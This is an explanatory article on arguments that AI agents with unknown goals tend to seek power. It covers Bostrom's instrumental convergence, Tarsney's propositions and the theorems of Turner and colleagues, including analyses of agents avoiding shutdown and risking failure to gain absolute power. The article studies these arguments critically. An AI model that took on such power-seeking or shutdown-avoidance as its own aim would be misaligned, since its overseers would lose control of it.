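# Symmetric probability distributions over utility functions in arguments about AI goals

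## Why a claim about most goals needs a probability distribution

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that represents how much an agent values it for its own sake. A probability distribution over utility functions is symmetric if it stays the same when utilities are swapped between any outcomes, so that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Some arguments about artificial intelligence use such distributions to try to predict what an agent would probably do when its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, are unknown. The best-known prediction is that most agents would try to survive and gain power. Whether it holds depends on what "most" and "probably" mean when the number of possible goals is infinite.

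### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

The arguments use a setting from decision theory. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent moving through a decision tree. At some points the agent picks a branch, and at others the branch is random, with known probabilities. Every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes, which are final results with nothing further to decide. A plan for the whole tree, combined with the chance events in it, yields a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. A plan that is certain to lead to one outcome also counts as a lottery, with probability 1 on that outcome.

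The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

An expected utility maximiser follows a plan whose lottery has the highest expected utility available. It values a later choice at the expected utility of the best lottery that choice offers. Tarsney grants that this is a substantive assumption about agents, but it concerns how they pursue their goals and leaves open what the goals are.

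Suppose an agent gives candy a utility of 1, chocolate 0.4 and a hug 0. An even chance of candy or a hug has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent prefers it to guaranteed chocolate. If chocolate had a utility of 0.6, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the agent would take the chocolate. So a utility function contains more information than a ranking.

It also contains less information than it appears to. Under the standard axioms of rational preference, an agent's preferences between lotteries determine its utility function only "up to positive affine transformation", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts it. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each gives a function that describes the same agent, so the scale and zero point are conventions, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.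 For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 5 turns the utilities 1, 0.4 and 0 into 15, 9 and 5. The even chance of candy or a hug is now worth 10, still more than the 9 for chocolate.

Tarsney uses this freedom to put all utilities between 0 and 1. The convention is harmless so long as it favours no outcome. Setting the utility of candy at 0 for every agent would describe each agent equally well, but it would rule out a symmetric distribution, because candy's utility would be fixed while the utilities of other outcomes varied. The only exception would be if every agent were indifferent between all outcomes.

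### Bostrom's two theses

The claim that these tools are meant to sharpen comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defends two theses about intelligent agents. According to the first, the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent machine could want nothing except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which goals are possible, and it doesn't imply that all goals are equally probable or assign a probability to any of them. Bostrom adds that one might know an agent's goals in advance, for example because its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, or because it was made by copying a human brain and inherited human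 motives.

Where such knowledge is missing, Bostrom proposes to predict behaviour from the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The standard example is survival. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it does not value its own existence. Bostrom's other examples include acquiring resources and keeping one's final goals from changing. He also states the thesis more strongly, claiming that the instrumental goals are useful for "almost any final goal".

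The thesis includes a step from what would be useful to agents to what they will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls these two parts Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and Gallow draws nearly the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow gives the example that being a billionaire would help with many ends, but trying to become one takes time and may well fail. Predicting behaviour therefore requires comparing whole options, including their drawbacks and risks, and not just the value of success. Expected utility provides that comparison when the utility function is known, but when it is unknown, the thesis requires some way to state that the comparison has the same result for a wide range of utility functions.

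### Why a wide range of goals has no definite size

Counting utility functions can't show which of two options most of them favor, because infinitely many favor each. Gallow proves this for any two options with different expected consequences. Because the expected consequences differ, the first option makes some set of outcomes more probable than the second does. If every outcome in that set has utility *x* and every other outcome has a lower utility *y*, the first option has the higher expected utility, and there are infinitely many such pairs *x*, *y*. Swapping the two options in the argument shows that infinitely many other utility functions favor the second.

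But those pairs all describe the same agent on different scales, since any such *x* and *y* can be rescaled to 1 and 0. Goals that really differ require a third outcome. Suppose candy has utility 1, chocolate has utility 0, and a hug has some utility *t* between them. All these agents prefer candy to chocolate, but their goals differ with *t*. An agent with *t* = 0.3 would give up a certain hug for an even chance of candy or chocolate, while one with *t* = 0.7 would not. There are infinitely many values of *t*, and swapping the utilities of candy and chocolate gives an equally large family of agents that prefer chocolate.

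If "a wide range" meant "infinitely many", almost everything would be a convergent instrumental goal. Whenever survival and destruction lead to different lotteries, infinitely many utility functions rank survival higher, and infinitely many rank it lower.

Comparing the sizes of the infinities doesn't help either, because the two families above match one to one, and so do families that look very unequal. For example, multiplying by ten pairs the values of *t* below 0.1 one to one with all the values below 1. For "most" to mean anything here, we need a way to assign sizes to sets of utility functions, and a probability distribution provides one. Tarsney accordingly paraphrases the claim that most final goals make something rational to pursue as the claim that an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. This agent maximises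 expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that still has to be chosen.

### Candy now, or a choice later

A small example shows how much the answer matters. Suppose an agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Its utility depends only on which of the three it gets. Because it can get any of them for certain, its choice is determined by how it ranks them, not by how large the utilities are. Ignoring ties, there are six possible rankings.

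| Best | Second | Worst | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Take candy |
| Candy | Hug | Chocolate | Take candy |
| Chocolate | Candy | Hug | Wait |
| Chocolate | Hug | Candy | Wait |
| Hug | Candy | Chocolate | Wait |
| Hug | Chocolate | Candy | Wait |

Waiting is better in four of the six rankings. A symmetric distribution over utility functions turns this count into a probability. Swapping utilities between outcomes can change any of the six rankings into any other, so if the distribution stays the same under every such swap, all six are equally probable. If ties also have probability zero, each ranking has probability 1/6, and the agent waits with probability 4/6, or 2/3. This holds for every such distribution, whether it makes the agent's second choice nearly as good as its first or nearly as bad as its last.

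Ties have little effect on this result. If the agent picks at random between equally good options, as Tarsney's random agents do, a tie between only two of the outcomes still leaves the overall probability of waiting at 2/3. The probability falls only if the agent is indifferent between all three outcomes, in which case it waits with probability 1/2.

The same agent with the same options can have a different probability of waiting if the distribution changes. If each of the two rankings with candy at the top has probability 45%, and each of the other four has 2.5%, the probability that the agent waits is 4 × 2.5%, or 10%. Every ranking is still possible, and waiting is still better in four of the six.

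The second distribution is coherent. It would suit someone who knew that a developer had trained the agent to fetch candy and thought the training had probably worked. Gallow raises a similar doubt about random goals, since an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform it than to want any of the countless alternatives, but sets the doubt aside for the sake of argument. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, face the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, where a reward function gives a number to every state that an agent passes through. They write that what the best policies tend to look like "seems to depend on one's prior beliefs" about the reward function.

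### Permutations, orbits and two kinds of distribution

The swapping in the candy example has a general form. A permutation is a relabelling of outcomes that moves utilities between them and keeps the same list of values. Write a utility function as three numbers, for candy, chocolate and a hug in that order. Exchanging candy and chocolate turns (1, 0.4, 0) into (0.4, 1, 0). The orbit of a utility function is the set of all the functions that permutations can make from it, the original included. The orbit of (1, 0.4, 0) has six members:

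- (1, 0.4, 0) and (1, 0, 0.4), for which candy is best;
- (0.4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.4), for which chocolate is best;
- (0.4, 0, 1) and (0, 0.4, 1), for which a hug is best.

When values repeat, the orbit is smaller. That of (1, 0, 0) has three members, and waiting is better for two of them.

There are infinitely many orbits, but every utility function belongs to exactly one, and each orbit is finite if there are finitely many outcomes. Turner and colleagues can therefore define "most" by comparing counts within each orbit. Counting still involves choosing a distribution, because it gives every member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

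A symmetric distribution is a probability distribution over utility functions that stays the same under every permutation of the outcomes. Statisticians call it exchangeable, and much of the literature on AI calls it permutation-invariant. One can produce any such distribution by choosing a list of utility values by any method, then assigning the values to the outcomes in random order. Symmetry constrains only the assignment, so the list might nearly always consist of high values with a single low one, which describes an agent that is easy to please, or of low values with a single high one.

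An IID (independent and identically distributed) distribution draws each outcome's utility independently from the same source. It is always symmetric, because the probability of a whole list of utilities is the product of the probabilities of its entries, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. But a symmetric distribution need not be IID. For example, giving each of the six functions in the orbit of (1, 0.4, 0) a probability of 1/6 produces a symmetric distribution. Candy and chocolate each have utility 1 with probability 1/3, so if their utilities were independent, both would have utility 1 with probability 1/9. That never happens, because each function contains a single 1.

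An IID distribution that draws each outcome's value from the same three values, with probability 1/3 each, gives equal probability to 27 functions instead of six. Three of these, such as (1, 1, 1), give every outcome the same value, and they lower the probability of waiting slightly, from 2/3 to 35/54, or about 65%. If the values are instead drawn IID from a continuous range, such as the numbers between 0 and 1 with equal density, ties have probability zero and the probability of waiting is 2/3 again.

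Researchers have taken four positions on using these distributions. Tarsney holds that ignorance of an agent's final goals justifies symmetry, though not independence, and proves under two further conditions that random agents lean towards power, in several senses of the word. Turner and colleagues start from any reward function, symmetric or not, and use a swapping argument to show that, in environments with the right structure, at least as many of its permutations favour keeping options open as favour closing them. Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, with independence between outcomes, but finds that they favour only a few kinds of means, which do not include survival or acquiring resources. Thorstad, like Belrose and Pope (2024) in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objects that an AI system gets its goals from training, so the number of goals it might have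 had is a poor guide to the ones it will have.

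## The case for symmetry as a model of ignorance

Tarsney believes that most final goals give an agent reason to seek power, in some sense, but finds earlier proofs of this too narrow. The agents in Turner and colleagues' theorems maximise a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumes a world divided into regions, with fixed rules for how resources in one period produce resources in the next. Results that depend on such details give limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. Tarsney therefore allows any finite decision tree and any utility function over its outcomes, and represents ignorance of the agent's goals by placing conditions on the probability distribution over utility functions.

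### Three conditions on a random utility function

Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be symmetric, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to favour one outcome over another. It must also be regular, meaning it gives positive probability to every region of utility functions with positive volume. With three outcomes, each utility function is a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and volume means ordinary volume in that cube. Tarsney requires regularity because ignorance gives no grounds for ruling out any utility function. Finally, functions that assign every outcome the same utility must have probability zero, since a system indifferent to everything has in effect no final goals and doesn't seem to be an agent.

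Regularity alone would not exclude such systems. The functions that assign every outcome the same utility form a line through the cube, from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), and a line has no volume. A symmetric, regular distribution could still put 90% of its probability on agents that do not care what happens.

Regularity is also a weak condition. It guarantees that some agents of every kind are possible, but it doesn't determine how common they are. The distribution that picks at random from the orbit of (1, 0.4, 0) isn't regular, because every other utility function has probability zero. But if we use that distribution 99% of the time, and otherwise draw each utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the mixture is regular. The same is true if we replace 99% with any figure below 100%.

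Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or uniformly distributed, because ignorance does not clearly justify either assumption. If utilities were independent, learning the utility of one outcome would not change our probabilities for the others. Suppose there are ten outcomes, including getting candy and getting chocolate. We think an agent is equally likely to be easy to please, valuing nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, or hard to please, valuing one at 1 and nine at 0. In each case, the exceptional outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten. Candy and chocolate then each have a 50% chance of being worth 1. But if we learn that candy is worth 1, the agent is probably easy to please, and the chance that chocolate is also worth 1 rises to 80%. Someone ignorant of the agent's goals could reasonably hold these beliefs, even though they violate independence.

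Because the assumptions are so weak, Tarsney mostly proves which of two options is more probable, without saying by how much. With independent uniform utilities, one could calculate the probability of any choice in any decision tree, but Tarsney leaves such calculations to future research.

### Grades of convergence and kinds of power

The results concern a choice between two options, A and B, each of which leads to a further part of the decision tree. An option offers a lottery if some plan for that part of the tree would produce the lottery. Tarsney calls a ranking of options weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the lower-ranked one. The ranking is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and absolutely convergent if the agent always chooses it with probability 1. "Always"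 means for every pair of options that the ranking orders and every distribution that meets the three conditions, so a single exception refutes a claim of convergence.

Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, and he makes "wider" precise in four ways. Two of them use the interior of a set of lotteries. A lottery is in the interior if every lottery close enough to it is also in the set.

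| Power relation | A gives more power than B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | Strict, not absolute |
| Interiority | Every lottery that B offers is in the interior of the set that A offers | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after some permutation of the outcomes in B's lotteries | Weak, not strict |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after some permutation of the outcomes in B's lotteries | Strict, not absolute |

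The grades in the last column come from Tarsney's Propositions 1 to 4, one for each row. Inclusion and permuted inclusion also have a version in which A gives at least as much power as B but need not offer anything extra. The weak result for permuted inclusion uses that version. The propositions about the two permuted relations are true only after a small correction to the definitions of those relations.

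### Two results that do not need symmetry

As an example of inclusion, suppose B offers a choice between candy and chocolate, and A offers candy, chocolate or a hug. An agent that likes hugs best takes A. Any other agent finds its favourite in both options and picks between them at random. Under a symmetric distribution without ties, the agent likes hugs best with probability 1/3, so it takes A with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3.

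Proposition 1 generalises the example. Because an agent can randomise between plans, the lotteries that B offers include every mixture of one another, so they form a convex set. For any lottery that A offers outside this set, the hyperplane separation theorem guarantees a utility function that ranks it above everything inside. Small changes to that function do not alter the ranking, so a region of utility functions strictly favours A, and regularity gives that region positive probability. No agent strictly favours B, because A offers everything that B does. Indifferent agents split evenly between A and B, so the agents who strictly favour A make it the more likely choice overall.

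The proof for interiority is shorter. Unless an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it prefers some outcome to another. Moving a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one turns B's best lottery into one the agent likes more. A also offers this improved lottery, because B's best lottery is in the interior of A's set. So every agent with such a preference strictly prefers A, and the third condition ensures that a random agent has such a preference with probability 1.

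Neither proof uses symmetry. Proposition 1 needs regularity, and Proposition 2 needs only the condition that excludes agents without preferences. Both results therefore hold even when we know a great deal about an agent's goals, although Tarsney offers the three conditions as a model of ignorance. For example, if an agent trained to fetch candy has a 90% chance of liking candy best, Proposition 2 still predicts that it will choose an option that is superior by interiority.

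### Survival, information and the charge of triviality

Tarsney applies the two results to several of the goals on Bostrom's list. Once destroyed, an agent can do nothing, so only one lottery is left to it. If it survives, it can presumably produce the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can usually produce others. Survival therefore gives it more power by inclusion, and typically by interiority. Tarsney admits that this takes "a modicum of idealization", namely that outcomes do not record whether the agent survived, or that a surviving agent can still destroy itself later. Without this idealisation, an agent whose only goal is to kill itself, like one that Gallow describes, could by surviving lose access to the one outcome it wants.

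Information works in a similar way. Suppose an agent must open one of two boxes, and knows that one contains candy and the other chocolate but not which is which. Whichever box it opens, it has an even chance of each. If it can look inside first without giving anything up, it can still get that even chance by ignoring what it sees, but it can also guarantee itself candy or guarantee itself chocolate. Looking gives the agent more lotteries to choose from, and every agent that prefers one sweet to the other would rather look.

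This is close to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to earlier work, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Tarsney also considers all-purpose resources, such as money, energy and computing power, but regards the connection as looser because few resources help with every possible end.

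One might object that these results are trivial because, as Gallow points out, power is useful by definition if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Birthday candles are useful in the same sense if having them requires giving nothing up, but that gives us no reason to expect superintelligent machines to carry them. Tarsney replies that inclusion and interiority compare sets of lotteries without reference to the agent's ends, so the propositions about them are not true by definition, even if they are elementary. The propositions also imply that agents may give something up for power. If A is superior to B by interiority, every agent that cares what happens would accept some risk of a bad outcome to get A instead of B.

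That implication can be quantified. Suppose A lets an agent take whichever of B's lotteries it would pick and move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If the agent's worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1, it can shift 10% from the worst to the best, so A's expected utility is at least 0.1 higher than B's. A risk *p* of ending up with the worst outcome instead of A lowers the agent's expected utility by at most *p*. So every agent that prefers some outcomes to others would accept any risk below 10% to get A rather than B. This substantive prediction follows from just the definition of interiority and the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility.

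Gallow's concern about what an agent gives up to pursue power still applies. Once A closes off a single lottery that B offers, neither inclusion nor interiority holds. Tarsney concedes that real options are rarely if ever related in either way, and compares his results to theorems about free information and infinitely repeated games, which help us understand the world even though it contains neither. The comparison is fair when an agent gives up little by choosing A. When A and B lead to substantially different outcomes, a prediction needs some other basis, which symmetry is meant to provide.

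### When options lead to different outcomes

In the choice between taking candy now and waiting, neither option includes the other, since an agent that waits can get chocolate or a hug but not candy. Tarsney proposes disregarding which particular outcomes an option makes available, because a measure of power meant to predict behaviour when an agent's goals are unknown shouldn't depend on those goals. If a permutation of the outcomes turns the lotteries that option B offers into those that option A offers, the two options give equal power. Swapping candy and chocolate turns a certainty of candy into a certainty of chocolate, which is one of the lotteries that waiting offers. Waiting therefore gives more power by permuted inclusion.

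Proposition 3 implies that a random agent is at least as likely to choose waiting as candy. Let B's copy be the option that results from relabelling B, and let each utility function be paired with the one that results from the same exchange of outcomes. If B has higher utility than its copy under one member of a pair, the copy has higher utility than B by the same margin under the other. A symmetric distribution makes the two members equally probable, so B and its copy are equally likely to be the better option. Since A offers everything in the copy, and perhaps more, A is at least as likely as B to be the better of the two. This argument requires symmetry. If training has made candy the agent's likely favourite, the agent will probably not wait, even though waiting still gives more power by permuted inclusion.

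The extra lotteries that A offers need not make it more popular. Tarsney gives an example in which B is a single lottery, while A offers two lotteries and any mixture of them:

| | Candy | Chocolate | Hug |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| A, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| A, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Exchanging candy and chocolate turns B into the first lottery in A, so A gives more power by permuted inclusion. But the probability of a hug is 1/6 in every lottery, so the choice depends only on whether the agent prefers candy or chocolate. Agents that prefer candy choose B, and agents that prefer chocolate choose A and then take the second lottery. The additional lottery benefits only agents that would have chosen A without it. The two preferences are equally probable, so a random agent chooses A with probability 1/2, and permuted inclusion isn't strictly convergent.

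Tarsney's definition allows any permutation, but the proof works only if applying the permutation twice restores the original order, as when outcomes swap in pairs. Consider two lotteries over candy, chocolate and a hug, the first with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the second with 20%, 50% and 30%. Moving every probability one place along turns the first lottery into the second, and moving them back reverses the change, so the two give equal power by Tarsney's definition. A random agent should therefore be equally likely to choose either. Suppose that with probability 99% the agent values one outcome, picked at random, at 1 and the others at 0, and that otherwise its three utilities are independent and uniform. This distribution meets all three conditions. An agent that values only candy prefers the first lottery, but one that values only chocolate or only hugs prefers the second.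 Overall, the agent chooses the second lottery about two thirds of the time.

Turner and colleagues avoid this problem. As Thorstad explains, when they compare the options available from two states, they allow only relabellings that swap some pairs of states and leave the rest unchanged. Adding the same restriction to Tarsney's permuted relations makes Propositions 3 and 4 true. The restricted relations fail to rank some options that his definitions rank, but his own examples all swap outcomes in pairs, so the restriction does not affect them.

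Proposition 4 shows how to recover a strict result. Suppose B is a lottery with a 30% chance of candy, 50% of chocolate and 20% of a hug. If the agent chooses A, 90% of the time it faces a lottery with a 50% chance of candy, 30% of chocolate and 20% of a hug, and the other 10% of the time it can choose the outcome. Exchanging candy and chocolate in B gives this same lottery, which is in the interior of the set of lotteries that A offers. So A gives more power than B by permuted interiority.

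By the pairing argument, an agent is as likely to prefer B to its copy as the reverse. Every agent that prefers the copy chooses A, but so do some agents that slightly prefer B to the copy. For example, if an agent values candy at 0.95, chocolate at 1 and a hug at 0, its expected utility is 0.785 for B, 0.775 for the copy and 0.7975 for A. A is worth the most because the chance to name an outcome is worth more to this agent than the small difference between candy and chocolate. Tarsney proves that such agents exist in general by moving gradually from a utility function that ranks B above the copy to one that ranks the copy above B. Some function in between ranks the two equally and ranks A strictly higher. Nearby functions that rank B slightly above the copy also rank A above B. These functions fill a region with positive volume, which has positive probability by regularity, so an agent is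 more likely to choose A than B.

The result doesn't hold for every agent, since one that values only chocolate assigns B an expected utility of 0.5 and A only 0.37. This conclusion is right even though Tarsney's own example of such an agent does not fit his definition. The example involves a choice between two certain outcomes, whose mixtures form a line with no interior.

### Absolute power

None of the four relations ranks every pair of options, and Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking could be convergent without further assumptions about the distribution. He expects the results to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power ranks above every other situation by inclusion, because an agent that has it can produce every possible lottery. It also ranks above them by interiority,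 except when the other situation lets the agent make some event certain, such as getting either candy or chocolate. Absolute power may be impossible, but expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

An agent may have to risk failure to gain control over which outcome occurs. Suppose it can either accept a lottery that gives each of three outcomes with equal probability, or make an attempt that lets it choose any outcome if it succeeds and leaves it with its worst outcome if it fails. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 1/3 from the lottery, so it makes the attempt if the probability of failure is below 2/3. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 expects 2/3 from the lottery, so it makes the attempt only if the probability of failure is below 1/3. If that probability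 is below 1/3, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others makes the attempt. If it is between 1/3 and 2/3, the decision depends on how much the agent values its second-ranked outcome relative to its best and worst, which symmetry does not determine.

Tarsney therefore expects the results to be less informative if AI agents live in a world like the present one, where many parties hold power and even the strongest cannot hope to control everything. In such a world, trying to gain power would be very risky and would close off attractive outcomes, such as a quiet private life. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, write that the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments "remains under investigation". They suggest strengthening the arguments by assuming more about the environment, for example that AI systems face constant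 destruction and replacement by better models.

Because absolute power ranks highest by inclusion alone, its appeal doesn't depend on symmetry or on an agent having dangerous goals. An agent devoted to human welfare could also use it. One agent's absolute power also doesn't necessarily take power away from others. In Tarsney's example, several friends order a pizza together, and each is so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also try to disempower others.

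### Aversion to power and the goals of real systems

In the model, an agent values options only for the outcomes they lead to. An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, and so refuse a more powerful option even when it would lead to better outcomes. Tarsney accepts that if such aversions can be arbitrarily strong, no goal is absolutely convergent. But he thinks the weak and strict results may still hold. He suggests that someone ignorant of an agent's basic preferences has no reason to think an intrinsic aversion to power more likely than an intrinsic attraction to it.

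We can make the suggestion precise by adding a number to the value of the more powerful option, A, that is positive if the agent likes seeking power and negative if it dislikes it. Suppose the number's distribution is symmetric about zero and independent of the agent's utilities for outcomes. If A includes everything that B offers, every agent with a positive number chooses A, and so does any agent whose aversion is smaller than A's advantage. A random agent is therefore still at least as likely to choose A as B. But the symmetry between attraction and aversion is an additional assumption that does not follow from swapping utilities between outcomes. It would also be a poor description of a system whose developers had trained it to avoid taking power.

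Tarsney does not claim that his theorems alone show AI to be dangerous. Going from a default tendency towards power to a catastrophic risk requires at least two more premises: that developers would struggle to be confident, before deploying an agent, that training had removed the tendency, and that a highly capable agent that valued power would pose a catastrophic danger. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because aligning AI systems may turn out not to be hard. He also does not argue that the final goals of real AI agents will be random or nearly random, and allows that these goals might predictably make agents reluctant to seek power, or harmless if they gained it.

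## The case for counting permutations of every utility function

Tarsney's Proposition 3 relies on a symmetric distribution over utility functions, so anyone who rejects the distribution can reject the conclusion. Alexander Turner and his co-authors tried to avoid choosing a distribution. In 2019, Turner had assumed that the rewards of the states in an agent's environment were independent and identically distributed (IID), which gave exact probabilities. If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and every path ends in a state it can never leave, the probability that the best final state belongs to a given group is that group's share of all the final states. In the choice between taking candy and waiting, two of the three final states require waiting, so the probability that waiting is best is 2/3.

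Turner acknowledged that he could prove little without this assumption, because a tailored distribution could make any part of the environment attractive to most agents. For example, a distribution could make candy the favourite 90% of the time. The theorems that Turner and colleagues published in 2021 instead start with any reward function, however it arose, and compare how many of its permutations favour each option.

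### The swapping proof

The candy example illustrates the core of the argument. If a utility function makes candy strictly better than both chocolate and a hug, exchanging the utilities of candy and chocolate gives chocolate the highest utility, so waiting becomes strictly better. The new function is in the same orbit as the original because exchanging two utilities is a permutation.

No two functions that favour candy turn into the same function that favours waiting, because making the same exchange a second time restores the original function. If two different functions turned into the same one, the second exchange would have to restore both, which is impossible. So each function that favours candy has its own partner that favours waiting, which means at least as many functions favour waiting as favour candy.

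Exchanging candy with a hug gives each of these functions another partner. The first exchange puts chocolate at the top and this one puts a hug there, so no function can be a partner of both kinds. In the orbit of (1, 0.4, 0), where the numbers are the utilities of candy, chocolate and a hug, the partners are:

| Candy is best | After exchanging candy and chocolate | After exchanging candy and a hug |
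|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, 1, 0) | (0, 0.4, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0.4) | (0, 1, 0.4) | (0.4, 0, 1) |

The proof does not depend on the values 1, 0.4 and 0. In every orbit, at least twice as many functions strictly favour waiting as strictly favour candy.

The two-thirds claim has to allow for ties. The orbit of (1, 1, 0) has three members. Only (0, 1, 1) makes waiting strictly better, and the other two make the agent indifferent between candy and waiting. The comparison still holds because no member strictly favours candy, but only one third of the orbit strictly favours waiting. In every orbit, waiting is at least as good as candy for at least two thirds of the members.

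### Rewards over time

Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Each process has a finite set of states and a set of actions that lead from one state to another, possibly at random. The agent collects the reward of every state it passes through, and multiplies a reward *t* steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Tarsney calls this work the closest precedent for his own and considers the setting the main difference between them.

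A discounted visit distribution lists how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted by the same factor, γ, as later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, and an agent moves from its starting state to candy and stays there for ever. It visits the start once, and its discounted visits to candy total 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the value of its policy is R(start) + 9R(candy). This is a weighted sum of rewards, just as expected utility is a weighted sum of utilities, so the swapping proof still works if one option contains a copy of the other. This means that a single set of swaps between pairs of states turns every visit distribution the smaller option offers into one the larger option offers.

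For example, suppose the agent can move to candy and stay there, or move to chocolate, where it can either stay or go on to a hug that lasts forever. Because the agent can stay at chocolate, exchanging candy and chocolate turns the candy option into part of the chocolate option. The theorem on optimal actions then applies, assuming no third action leads into either part of the environment. For any reward function and discount rate, at least as many permutations of the function make only the chocolate option optimal as make only the candy option optimal. The reverse claim is false unless the candy option also contains a copy of the chocolate option.

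The discount rate can affect how far the count exceeds this minimum. With the reward of the start held fixed, there are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 0.4 and 0 to candy, chocolate and a hug. Going to chocolate is better in four of the six at a discount rate of 0.9, but in only three at 0.1. The difference comes from the assignment that gives candy 0.4, chocolate 0 and a hug 1. At 0.9 the agent passes through chocolate to reach the hug, but at 0.1 it takes the candy because it discounts the hug's later reward more heavily.

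The requirement of a copy is stricter than it looks. In the original example, the agent must pass through a waiting state, which has its own reward, so it reaches chocolate one step later than it would have reached candy. Relabelling the states cannot remove that delay. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the rewards of the five states are 0, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 in some order. Of the 20 members of this orbit, candy is strictly better in nine, waiting, which keeps options open, is strictly better in only seven, and the agent is indifferent in four.

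Turner and colleagues have a separate theorem for agents that maximise average reward in the long run, for which a delay of one step makes no difference. It implies that such agents tend not to end up in any particular state that they can never leave. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as such a state, so these agents tend to avoid being shut down when they could end up somewhere else. They may still pass through states in which they could remain for ever. For example, a robot that can idle in the middle of a room may well pass through the middle, but it is unlikely to stay there for ever.

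### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem about power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the value of the best policy starting from state *s*. The power of *s* is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state that the agent is already in, which it can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

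Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that can only stay with candy has a power of 1/2, the average reward of one state. An agent at chocolate can stay forever with either chocolate or a hug, whichever has the higher reward, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

This measure depends on a distribution over reward functions, unlike Tarsney's power relations, which compare sets of lotteries. Turner and colleagues therefore state their theorem for every distribution with bounded rewards. Permuting a distribution means applying the same relabelling to every reward function in it. If the visit distributions available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, then at least as many permuted versions of the distribution give the first state strictly more power than the second as give it strictly less.

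This definition of power does not imply that optimal agents seek it. Suppose the last example also had a path from candy to chocolate, and the agent were very patient. From candy, the agent could then end up with any of the three, so its power there would be close to 3/4, compared with 2/3 at chocolate. But an agent that prefers chocolate or a hug would have no reason to stop at candy first. Only agents that like candy best would go there first, so with independent uniform rewards, candy, the state with more power, would be the better first choice only one third of the time. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same figures.

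### How the majority grows with the number of copies

"At least half" is a weak guarantee when the larger option offers hundreds of times as many outcomes. Turner and colleagues conjectured that if one direction leads to 500 times as many options as another, it should be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli proved a precise version of this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

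Let S be a small set of lotteries and L a larger one. L contains *n* copies of S if *n* relabellings of the outcomes turn S into subsets L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ of L. Each relabelling must swap pairs of outcomes and leave the other copies unchanged. In the candy example, *n* is 2. Swapping candy with chocolate turns a certainty of candy into a certainty of chocolate and leaves the certainty of a hug unchanged. Swapping candy with a hug turns the certainty of candy into a certainty of a hug and leaves the certainty of chocolate unchanged.

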